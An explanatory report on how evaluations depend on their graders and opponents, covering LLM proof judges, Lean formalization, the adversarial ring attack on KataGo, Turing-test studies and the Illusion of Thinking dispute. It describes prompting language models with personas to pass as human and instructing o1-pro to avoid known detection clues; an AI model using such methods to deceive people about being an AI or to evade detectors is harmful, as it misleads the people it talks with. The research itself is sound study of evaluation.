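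### LLM judges, task by task

Whether an LLM judge is reliable depends heavily on what it has to judge.

| Task | How the judge did |
|---|---|
| Compare a final answer with the key | Agreed with the true label for 99.65% of responses |
| Classify a response to a false statement | Agreed with a human annotator on 95 of 100 responses |
| Mark a contest proof correct or incorrect | GPT-5 agreed with the human label for 89.3% of proofs; two humans agreed on 90.4% |
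| Mark a university-level proof as a pass or fail | GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38.0% of the proofs that experts had failed |

Comparing answers is easy because the judge only has to recognise that two expressions are equal. MathArena had used a program for this, but it became unreliable as the answers grew more complicated. The 99.65% figure comes from running the new LLM judge on all earlier editions of ArXivMath. It measures how well the judge applies the answer key, so it doesn't cover mistakes in the key or bad reasoning behind a right answer. On BrokenArXiv, three of the five disagreements were the human annotator's mistakes.

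In *QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), five models wrote proofs for 272 university-level problems, and 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading them. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest of seven LLM judges, passed 74.1%, including 38.0% of the proofs the experts had failed. These wrongly passed proofs were about 12% of the total, or roughly one in six of those the judge passed.

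A judge's overall pass rate can be even more misleading. DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2% of the proofs, the closest of the judges' rates to the experts'. It passed 39.6% of the proofs the experts had failed and failed 12.3% of those they had passed, so about 12.8% of all proofs were false passes and 8.3% were false fails. It misjudged about one proof in five, but its overall pass rate was nearly right because most of the errors cancelled out.

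These error rates varied by subject, so a tester could not simply correct for them statistically. Several judges were too generous in combinatorics, where a proof often has to construct an object, and too harsh in complex analysis, where experts accept some standard steps without a full derivation. More detailed instructions hardly helped. When Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter rubric, its correlation with the human scores fell from 0.69 to 0.67.

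QEDBench tested older models than the ones now in use, so current judges may do better. A study from October 2026 still found a substantial gap, however. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, took correct solutions to the USAMO 2025 problems and planted errors in them, such as a lemma used without justification. This produced 48 solutions, which experts marked from 0 to 7. The researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

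$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the share of solutions to which one grader gave $i$ points and the other $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected if their marks were unrelated. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Because the difference is squared, a four-point disagreement counts 16 times as much as a one-point disagreement.

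Two experts reached 0.76, while the models stayed below 0.70 even when they had a correct solution and the marking scheme. Without those aids, the best model reached 0.53. This lower score is more relevant to research, where a new theorem usually comes without either aid.

These figures look worse than MathArena's for USAMO 2026, where GPT-5.4 almost matched the human marks. The solutions here were correct apart from the planted errors, which probably made those errors harder to find. MathArena's reviewers had also seen the judges' explanations before settling on their own marks. Both studies used only six problems, so neither gives a precise error rate for proofs in general.

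### What a formal proof leaves for the reader to check

Formal checking ensures that no step is overlooked, which matters most for long proofs. One ArXivLean problem is a one-sentence claim that certain large, highly connected networks always contain a loop through every point, and the original proof takes up nearly all of a 17-page paper. No model proved it in Lean, but if one did, a reader could trust the result after checking only the formal statement and its definitions.

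The same holds when an AI system produces a Lean-checked solution to a famous open problem. The check establishes that the formal statement follows from the axioms, regardless of who or what wrote the proof or how persuasive its explanation is, but it doesn't establish that the statement correctly expresses the problem.

A formalization can go wrong in its definitions as well as in the statement itself. Another ArXivLean problem is to prove that there are infinitely many different "kissing arrangements" of size 840 in 12 dimensions. In such an arrangement, 840 equal spheres touch a central one without overlapping. If the formal definition left out the ban on overlapping, the result would be trivial, but Lean would still accept a proof. The same would happen if the definition counted a rotated copy as a different arrangement, because one arrangement would then be enough to produce infinitely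 many.

To prevent such errors, MathArena has an author with Lean experience compare each formal statement with the claim in the paper. A separate tool, Comparator, checks that the model hasn't altered the statement it was given. A reader of a published proof should also check what the proof assumes, because Lean allows authors to add their own axioms or skip a step with the placeholder `sorry`. A Lean command lists everything a theorem depends on.

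Some testers now use AI to compare meanings too. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026), which analyses attempts at research problems in number theory, introduces an AI-assisted process that checks both the logic of a Lean submission and whether it expresses the intended claim. This could save experts a lot of time, but assessing meaning still takes judgement, which can miss a subtle error.

Dekoninck and colleagues suggest a future version of ArXivLean made of open problems, in which the model could prove either the formal statement of each problem or its negation. Such a benchmark would need no answer key, and a pass would normally mean that the model had solved an open problem. It would also depend heavily on the accuracy of the formal statements. An error like the missing "positive" in Fermat's theorem can make the negation easy to prove, and a pass would then show only that the model had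 found the error.

If a system solves a famous problem, a faithful formal statement and a valid proof show only that it produced the proof at least once, with whatever time, money and human help it had. Estimating how often it would succeed on similar problems also requires the failed attempts, which a Lean file doesn't record.

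## A superhuman Go program and an opponent built to beat it

Testers often disagree about whether the grader was right in coding and mathematics. The rules of the board game Go determine who won, but a program's record still depends on its opponents.

Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and try to surround territory. The empty points next to a connected group of stones are its liberties. When a player fills a group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board.

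### How KataGo came to be called superhuman

KataGo, first developed by David Wu, was the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022. It learned mostly by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who will win, with a search through possible continuations. Users set the number of positions it examines per move, called visits, and more visits make it stronger.

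Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimated the strength of KataGo's June 2022 network through a chain of matches between programs. They used Elo ratings, in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often each wins:

$$\Pr(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

| Player | Rating | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Top human in 2022 | 3,845 | Public ranking |
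| ELF OpenGo, an earlier program, at 80,000 visits | at least 4,245 | Won all 20 games against four leading professionals |
| ELF OpenGo's final version | 4,395 | About 150 points stronger |
| An early KataGo network, at 80,000 visits | 4,395 | Roughly level with ELF OpenGo at lower settings |
| The same network at 1,600 visits | 3,561 | Extrapolated effect of less search |
| June 2022 network, no search | 2,738 | Won 27 of 3,200 games against the player above |
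| June 2022 network, 512 visits | 4,500 | Measured effect of search |

At a rating of 4,500, KataGo should lose about 2% of its games to the best human. At 4,096 visits, its estimated rating is above 5,100, and it should lose fewer than one game in a thousand. The exact figures are uncertain because 20 wins in 20 games are compatible with a true win rate as low as 83%. The chain of comparisons also assumes that strength is transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C.

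Ratings like these come from games in which both sides play normally, where some positions almost never arise. One example is a large ring of connected stones that isn't already safe for some other reason. In a comment on the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's developer estimated that such rings occur naturally in less than 0.1% of games. Even if KataGo lost all of those games, its overall win rate would fall by less than 0.1 percentage points, too little to detect in most matches.

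### Training an opponent against a frozen KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained another program, the adversary, only to beat KataGo. They froze KataGo's network so that it couldn't adapt, and had the adversary play about a million games against it and earlier versions of it. The adversary learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas a normal Go program assumes that its opponent plays the way it does. The adversary had no other special advantage and could make only legal moves.

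The adversary trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones as it began to win. Its training used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's.

An earlier adversary had exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It held one corner and left a few stones scattered through KataGo's much larger territory. KataGo passed as if it had won, but under the computer rules in use, the territory containing those stones didn't count as KataGo's. Human players would normally agree that such stones were dead and remove them before counting. KataGo had trained under the computer rules, so the loss was real, but it's easy to dismiss as a technicality. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing too early and trained a new adversary, which found a weakness unrelated to scoring.

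The new adversary also beat KataGo without the restriction on passing:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The adversary used only 600 visits per move throughout. More search helped KataGo, but at 10 million visits a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. (With 50 games, the true win rate in the last row could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.)

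### The ring that KataGo misjudges

In a typical game, the adversary plays poor moves from the start and soon falls far behind. It sets up a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring. The adversary then gradually surrounds the ring. In this simplified position, X is KataGo and O is the adversary:

```
. O O . O O .
O X X X X X O
O X O O O X O
O X O . O X O
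O X O O O X O
O X X X X X O
. O O O O O .
```

The ring has one liberty left, the gap in the top row. If it is KataGo's turn, it can play in the centre, which captures the eight stones inside and saves the ring. If it is the adversary's turn, it can play in the gap and capture all 16 stones of the ring.

The traps in real games are deeper. In a sample of the adversary's wins against KataGo at 10 million visits, KataGo's last chance to save the game came, on average, about eight moves before the capture. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before losing the ring.

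Wu suspects that the network counts a group's liberties by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring, the count loops around and includes the same liberties again, so the group looks much safer than it is. He added in his forum comment that handling large rings correctly would probably take a more complex method, which isn't worth learning when such rings are so rare in the training games.

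People can exploit the weakness too. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and an expert Go player, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on the Go server KGS. The bot was a version of KataGo that others had set up. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, a handicap with which a human professional would beat virtually anyone. Other players have since used the attack against several leading programs.

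### A beginner can beat the adversary

The adversary is bad at Go. Tony Wang, another of the researchers and a novice player, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. When the team put it on KGS for a month, it played more than 2,300 games and ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

The adversary may have been at a disadvantage against human opponents because it predicted their moves as if they were KataGo's. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human play would have helped much, since the adversary also did badly against some other versions of KataGo.

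No single rating can describe these results. A 97.3% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 620 Elo points, so the adversary's games against KataGo at 4,096 visits would give it a rating above 5,700, far higher than any human's. Its games against people show that it is a beginner. The two opponents therefore put the same pair of players in opposite orders:

| Player being tested | Against a top professional | Against the adversary |
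|---|---|---|
| KataGo at 4,096 visits | Expected to win almost every game | Loses 97.3% of games |
| A novice human | Expected to lose almost every game | Won both published games |

A match against an opponent is an evaluator, and these two evaluators can't be ranked simply by strength. The professional exposes many weaknesses in a novice but would normally miss KataGo's, which the adversary exposes while revealing very little else. One system can fail a test that nearly everyone passes, so it would be a mistake to drop that test because the system has passed harder ones.

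Greater general strength does not necessarily protect a program either. As the adversary improved against KataGo's best network, it won less often against a much weaker early version. That version made many cautious defensive moves, which often happened to save its stones.

Even two versions of the adversary can rank differently depending on which KataGo network they play. KataGo's developers began training it on ring positions in December 2022, and by May 2023 it won all 400 games in one match against the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then retrained the adversary, raising its win rate against the May 2023 network to 47% at 4,096 visits. But its win rate against the June 2022 network fell from 97.3% to 55.8%.

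### Defences against known and new attacks

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, training new adversaries against each.

In the first defence, which KataGo's developers had adopted, a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, started from positions with dangerous rings. The developers later added positions from newer attacks. The second defence was a nine-round arms race in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary, and a new adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. For the third, the researchers built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network from the convolutional networks used in KataGo and other leading programs. Convolutional networks work by combining information from small neighbourhoods of the board, which might have explained why those programs shared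 the weakness.

The table shows the new adversaries' win rates when the defended program used different numbers of visits. A dash means the study's main results include no figure.

| Defended program | New adversary's method | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 91% | – | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | – | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | – | 75% | 56% |
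| After nine rounds | Ring, from continuing the arms race | – | 59% | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, with many stones open to capture | 81% | 4% | – |
| After nine rounds | Ring, after passing for the first few moves | 91% | 5% | – |
| Vision transformer | Ring | – | – | 78% |

Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo's December 2023 network is superhuman at only 64 visits. The vision transformer is much weaker and needs tens of thousands of visits to play at about the level of the best humans.

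In the arms race, each new version of KataGo learned to beat the previous adversary in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, and the nine rounds of defence took about an eighteenth as much computing power as the attacks. But KataGo's good record against old adversaries did not extend to new ones. To a human, the different rings are all much the same, and someone who knows how to beat one attack can almost certainly beat the others.

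A tester could also have easily overestimated the safety of the program with the nine-round defence. Two of the new adversaries won only 4% and 5% of games at 4,096 visits, and their training had stalled. Without the third, which won 59%, the defence would have looked close to a success. A failed search for an attack is only weak evidence about a program's worst case, and certifying the worst case takes more than a sample of games.

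The vision transformer made the same kind of error as KataGo. Tseng and colleagues constructed a position on an 11-by-11 board in which Black was winning. At 512 visits, the program estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9%. Swapping one stone broke the ring and reduced the estimate to 1.7%. The weakness therefore doesn't depend on convolutional networks. The researchers suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that practises only against itself may never learn to exploit its own blind spots.

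Most of the new attacks exploited the same weakness. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of the study, KataGo's developer stressed that the attack on the vision transformer and one of those on the nine-round defence still targeted rings. In the gift attack, by contrast, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating a board position then stops it from recapturing. This attack rarely works when KataGo searches much more deeply.

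Tseng and colleagues also cite a program that combines convolutional and transformer networks. It handled a set of ring positions better than a similar-sized convolutional network but still made mistakes. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) repeats the original finding of a win rate above 97%, but that figure is for the 2022 network. The latest network in the study of defences is from May 2024, so the study's figures don't measure how well later versions resist a newly trained adversary.

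Researchers still use KataGo as a measuring tool. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) uses it to measure tension in Go positions, mostly at 100 visits. The study used games KataGo had played against itself to check that the measure stayed stable at different search depths. This check is sensible for ordinary positions, but those games would rarely contain the rings that KataGo misjudges.

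### Was "superhuman" false?

The first version of the attack paper was titled *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*. Later versions, which included attacks on KataGo at much higher search settings, replaced "Professional-Level" with "Superhuman". The forum post that KataGo's developer commented on presented the same results as evidence that there were probably no superhuman Go programs. Its author originally called it *Go has been un-solved* but renamed it after readers objected to "un-solved".

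Pelrine's wins show that KataGo is not "superhuman at Go" in the sense many people would give the phrase, which is that no human can beat it. Large rings are rare in normal games, but this does little to protect the program, because Go players choose their moves and can steer towards a known weakness. KataGo's record from before the attack became public was weak evidence of how the program would do against someone who knew about the attack.

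The evidence behind the original claim still shows that KataGo is far stronger than any human against opponents who play normally, which is the strength that matters to someone who wants a practice partner or a second opinion on an ordinary game. Human champions have never faced an opponent that practised a million games against a frozen copy of them, so nobody knows how they would do in an equivalent test. Scientific American quotes Adam Gleave, one of the researchers, as now preferring the term "typically superhuman". Wu calls strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases".

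The two kinds of claim summarise the same results differently. If $w(o)$ is KataGo's win rate against opponent $o$, and $D(o)$ is the share of games it plays against that opponent, then

$$\text{average} = \sum_o D(o)\,w(o), \qquad \text{worst case} = \min_{o \in O} w(o),$$

where $O$ is the set of opponents under consideration.

Even the average win rate can change while the program stays the same. Suppose KataGo wins 99% of games against people who don't know the attack and, like the KGS bot against Pelrine, one game in 15 against people who do. If 10% of its opponents know the attack, its average falls to about 90%. If half of them do, it falls to about 53%.

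A worst-case claim also needs limits, because a perfect player would beat any program that made a decisive mistake. Tseng and colleagues propose asking whether a person of ordinary skill, taking over at a well-chosen moment and without hindsight, would consistently do much better than the program. A program can meet this standard and still lose to a stronger player, as long as it doesn't lose through an error that ordinary players avoid. KataGo fails the standard, because an amateur who took over at the critical moment could defend against these attacks virtually every time.

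## The Turing test with casual and experienced judges

The result of a Turing test depends on who asks the questions, just as KataGo's win rate depended on who played against it. Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) introduced the test. An interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, without seeing either, and has to decide which is the person.

Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. His claim therefore specifies the evaluator as well as the time and the success rate. In 1952 he added that the judges "should not be expert" about machines, as Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) note in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*.

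Turing's 70% figure was a forecast, not the criterion for passing. His criterion used as its baseline a version of the game in which a man pretends to be a woman. The machine passes if interrogators are no better at telling it from a person than they are at telling the man from the woman. Recent studies mostly use a simpler rule, under which a machine passes if interrogators do no better than guessing.

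### Jones and Bergen's experiment

Jones and Bergen (2025) reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* that two language models had passed by this rule. Their judges were 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant played four rounds as the interrogator and four as the human witness. Interrogators chatted with a human and an AI side by side for up to five minutes, then chose the one they thought was human. The median conversation was eight messages long.

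Every language model received a prompt saying that it was in a Turing test, with the rules and some recent news. For some games, the researchers added the persona of an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang, never ends a sentence with a full stop and mostly replies in fewer than five words. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) reprints the full text.

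The table shows how often interrogators chose the AI as the human:

| AI witness | Students | Prolific workers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69.2% | 75.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45.4% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26.4% | 47.1% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 27.7% | 42.1% |
| ELIZA | 18.3% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 16.7% | 25.4% |

Across both groups, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games with the persona and 36% without it. For Llama, the figures were 56% and 38%.

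ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, served as a check that the judges could spot a weak imitation. They usually could, though they picked it as the human in 23% of games. Some did so because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

The students were better judges than the Prolific workers for all six systems, perhaps because they could ask their fellow students about campus life. Against GPT-4.5 without the persona, the Prolific workers were right in 58% of games and the students in 72%, so by Turing's 70% threshold the model succeeded with the workers but narrowly failed with the students.

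### From "it passed" to "indistinguishable"

Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, quotes Jones as saying it is "relatively easy to prompt these models to be indistinguishable from humans". The experiment supports the narrower claim that these judges, with this much time and the questions they chose to ask, could not reliably pick out the human. The broader claim also assumes that a pass means the judges detected no difference, that other judges would do no better, and that more time or different questions would not help.

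The results for GPT-4.5 show that the judges did detect a difference between the witnesses but had the wrong idea of what a human sounds like. Each game has one human and one AI, so if judges choose the AI as the human in a share $w$ of games, their accuracy is $1 - w$. Guessing would make both 50%. Judges chose GPT-4.5 in 73% of games, so they were right in only 27%, and reversing their verdicts would have made them right in 73%.

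In the full version of their study, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), Jones and Bergen accept that the judges' preference for GPT-4.5 over the human witnesses could count as failing a test of indistinguishability. They reply that people vary too, so judges might well prefer one human over another. They also suggest that the human witnesses might have matched GPT-4.5 if someone had told them to play an introverted 19-year-old.

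An overall result near 50% can also hide a difference between conditions. In the games that Hager and colleagues later reused, the interrogators were right in 68.5% of the games without the persona and 39.9% of those with it, but their overall accuracy was 54.6%, close to guessing.

Small samples add to the problem. Llama with the persona passed among the students because they judged it human in 45.4% of games, which was not significantly below 50%. But with 108 games, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 36%, which would mean such judges were right nearly two-thirds of the time.

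### Other judges of the same conversations

To test whether other judges would do better, Hager and colleagues asked automated judges to pick the human witness in each of 557 pairs of transcripts from the five-minute games.

| Judge | All pairs | AI without persona | AI with persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original interrogators | 54.6% | 68.5% | 39.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% | 93.4% | 57.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.9% | 95.8% | 59.0% |

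GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns typical of language models, was right on 89.4% of all pairs, and the persona made little difference to its accuracy. It did worst on ELIZA, which isn't a language model, identifying it only 59% of the time. Without the ELIZA pairs, its accuracy works out to about 93%. The transcripts therefore contained enough information to identify most of the AI witnesses, even though the people in the conversations had missed it.

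The choice of detector mattered as much as the choice of human judge. DetectGPT, an open-source detector, scored 46.3% on the same transcripts. A tester who tried only DetectGPT might have concluded that the transcripts contained no detectable signs of AI.

GPTZero's result doesn't show that a person could learn to see the patterns it detects, so it hardly affects the warning that people chatting online can be fooled. The best automated judges also came out after the models they were judging and may have been trained on those models' output, so newer models could be harder for them to detect.

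AI judges can do worse than people. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested both on spoken dialogues, and human judges were right 73% of the time, while nine AI models averaged 45%. Several of the models labelled most dialogues as human. Agarwal (2026), in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human*, reports a study in which seven chatbots identified only three AI participants across 98 tests.

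### Readers who often write with language models

Jones and Bergen found no consistent link between interrogators' accuracy and how much they knew about language models or how often they used chatbots. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found a large effect of experience, but their readers judged finished non-fiction articles of up to 1,000 words and couldn't question the author.

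The study began with 30 magazine and newspaper articles and 30 written by GPT-4o under the same titles. Four readers who never used language models, or didn't use them for writing, flagged 57% of the AI articles and just over half of the human ones as AI-written. That is close to chance, yet they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. Five readers who often used language models for writing or editing flagged 93% of the AI articles and 3% of the human ones, without training or feedback.

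The groups were tiny. The researchers recruited four of the five experienced readers because their backgrounds resembled that of one early participant who had done very well. The study shows that such readers exist, but not how common they are.

The experienced readers then judged four more sets of 60 articles, some of them written to evade detection. For the last set, the researchers collected the readers' lists of clues and told OpenAI's o1-pro to avoid them. The table shows the share of AI articles that each judge caught.

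| AI articles | Majority of five readers | Weakest of the five | Pangram (commercial detector) | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 86.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 80.0% | 100% | 96.7% |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 100% | 86.7% | 100% | 100% |
| o1-pro | 96.7% | 16.7% | 100% | 76.7% |
| o1-pro, avoiding known clues | 100% | 0% | 90.0% | 46.7% |

The experienced readers' majority vote made one mistake in 300 articles, which was to miss an AI article. Pangram was the only automatic detector that came close, and a version of it designed for disguised text caught as many AI articles as the majority vote did. Much of the readers' success came from voting, since a single experienced reader missed about 13% of the AI articles on average.

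The experienced readers cited word choice most often, in 53% of their explanations. They knew which words the models overused, such as "crucial" and "testament". They also noticed predictable sentence patterns, a lack of surprises, and quotations in which every expert spoke the same way. Like the maintainers who reviewed AI patches, they knew from their own work what to look for. The inexperienced readers also looked at vocabulary and grammar, but they mistook any fancy word for a sign of AI and thought that people were more likely than AI to write grammatical sentences, when the opposite was true.

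Experience could also mislead readers. One reader identified at least 87% of the AI articles in each of the first three sets, but only 17% of o1-pro's, and none when o1-pro was avoiding known clues. This reader took contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-pro used both.

The skill may not carry over to live conversation. A five-word chat message has no quotations or concluding paragraph to examine, and the persona prompt removes much of the formal style that helps identify a model. But an interrogator can ask questions, and Jones and Bergen's interrogators were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or tried to override the model's instructions. Most made small talk instead, and the few who tried these approaches may have been better judges anyway. Jones and Bergen leave tests with expert interrogators to future work.

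### More time and different questions

Several studies have given interrogators more than five minutes:

| Study | AI witness | Time | Games | Judges who chose correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-5 with persona | 15 minutes | 150 | 41% |
| Jones and Bergen | Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 15 minutes | 151 | 44% |
| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | No limit | 37 | 97% |
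| Segersven and Henttonen | ChatGPT 5.2, in Finnish | No limit | 36 | 47% (8% undecided) |

Jones and Bergen's longer test used 205 new participants from Prolific, and the median conversation grew to 22 messages. Both models passed again, and the judges spotted ELIZA in 83% of games. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, compared with 73% for GPT-4.5 in the shorter test. This difference doesn't show that the extra ten minutes helped the judges, because the model also changed after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5.

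In Temtsin and colleagues' test, all but one of the 37 interrogators identified the AI, even though the researchers had excluded computer science and philosophy students to keep out experts. Having no time limit may have helped the interrogators, but the AI was also GPT-4-Turbo, an older model, prompted to use formal language. The study is good evidence that this model failed with this prompt, but we can infer little from it about newer models with better prompts.

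In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected Finnish judges to do well, because models are trained on much less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the written language. Games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but each participant was also answering someone else's questions, and judges asked only about five questions on average. Seventeen judges chose correctly, 16 chose wrongly and three were undecided. With so few games, the true accuracy of the judges who decided could plausibly be between about 34% and 69%.

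Many of the Finnish judges made the same mistake as the reader o1-pro fooled. They cited colloquial language as a sign of a human in 23 rounds, and were right in two, wrong in 15 and undecided in six. The model had written its own role prompt, which included instructions to use everyday expressions and incomplete sentences. Judges did better when they looked for known strengths and weaknesses of language models. Accuracy in this test therefore depended partly on how up to date the judges' ideas about AI were.

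Judges' knowledge of the subject can also matter. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model had the slang and the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. A judge who had never climbed might not have noticed anything missing.

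## Failed tests and how hard the tester tried

In Jones and Bergen's Turing tests, GPT-4.5 passed only when the researchers gave it a persona in the prompt. A tester who never tried this would have wrongly reported that the model couldn't pass.

Successes and failures therefore support claims of different strength. If the grader is sound, a single success shows that the model can do the task under the conditions of the test, though not how often. A failure shows only that one attempt, with one prompt, budget and grader, didn't succeed. Suppose $s(e)$ is the model's true success rate under settings $e$, $T$ is the set of settings the tester tried, and $E$ is the set of all settings the tester could have used. Then

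$$\max_{e \in T} s(e) \le \max_{e \in E} s(e).$$

Trying more settings can raise the left side but can't lower it, so the best rate found so far is a minimum for what the model can do. (Measured rates also include luck, so the best of many noisy measurements can come out too high.)

A failure is stronger evidence when the tester has tried other prompts and larger budgets without improvement. It is also stronger when another model has succeeded in the same set-up, because that rules out many faults in the set-up.

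### The *Illusion of Thinking* dispute

In June 2025 a team at Apple reported that reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, broke down on puzzles above a certain size. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles whose size they could adjust:

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move $n$ disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a spare peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | $2^n - 1$ |
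| Checker Jumping | Swap $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers in a row that has one empty space | $(n+1)^2 - 1$ |
| River Crossing | Take $n$ actors and their $n$ agents across in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern | Depends on the pattern |

The models had to list every move, and a program checked each one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 could use up to 64,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Each model tried each puzzle size 25 times.

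Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew and then dropped to almost zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, the drop began at seven or eight disks. Around that size, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Supplying the solution method in the prompt hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

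Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment drafted largely by the model Claude Opus, replied that the test itself had caused the failures. One objection was about the length of the answers. A move takes about 10 tokens to write, so the required list soon outgrows the budget:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
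| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

With a limit of 64,000 tokens, no model could pass at 13 disks or more, however good its method for solving the puzzle. Some models also cut their lists short and wrote that this was to save space. Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. Their accuracy was very high, though Lawsen ran too few trials to give a firm figure.

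Another objection was that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. With a boat for three people, nobody can get six or more pairs across safely. The grader counted every attempt at these puzzles as a failure, including any correct answer that the puzzle was impossible.

Lawsen also pointed out that the Blocks World prompt asked for a solution with the fewest possible moves, but the grader accepted any valid solution. Finding the shortest solution is much harder than finding one that works, so a model that followed the instructions may have spent its effort on a harder problem than the one being graded.

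### Which objections held up

Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper, dropping the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They defended their remaining results by looking at where the first illegal move occurred. With eight disks, it typically came around move 40 of 255, and with ten, within about the first 100 of 1,023, too early for the model to have run out of space for its answer.

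Lawsen's corrected figures support this reply. The first version of the comment assumed that models wrote out the full list of moves at every step, which would have exhausted the budget at about seven disks. Readers pointed out that models didn't do this, and the corrected limit was 12 or 13 disks. Most of the models had failed before nine. Lawsen's remaining explanation, that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write, doesn't account for illegal moves.

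Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the length explanation directly by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and giving it the new position before each request. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, with trouble starting at four disks. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without finishing. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) describes another test with up to eight disks, in which no answer hit the output limit.

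The River Crossing results changed much more. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, Gemini reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. That puzzle is long but easy. Two pairs cross, one pair rows back, and they repeat this until everyone is over. This takes 197 crossings and never separates an actor from their agent. Gemini did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of crossings work.

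Gemini also had little trouble when the boat held two people. Shojaee and colleagues had stressed that the models they tested failed with a two-person boat and three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves. Those models did fail, but the failure was not a limit of reasoning models in general.

### Small errors in long answers

A sudden collapse doesn't require a sudden change in the model. If a model gets each move right with probability $p$, independently of the others, its chance of solving a puzzle with $n$ disks is

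$$p^{\,2^n - 1}.$$

DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi in 18.2% of attempts, which corresponds to an error on about 0.7% of moves. At the same error rate, it would succeed in 43% of attempts with seven disks, 3% with nine and 0.1% with ten. Plotted against the number of disks, these success rates look like a collapse, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

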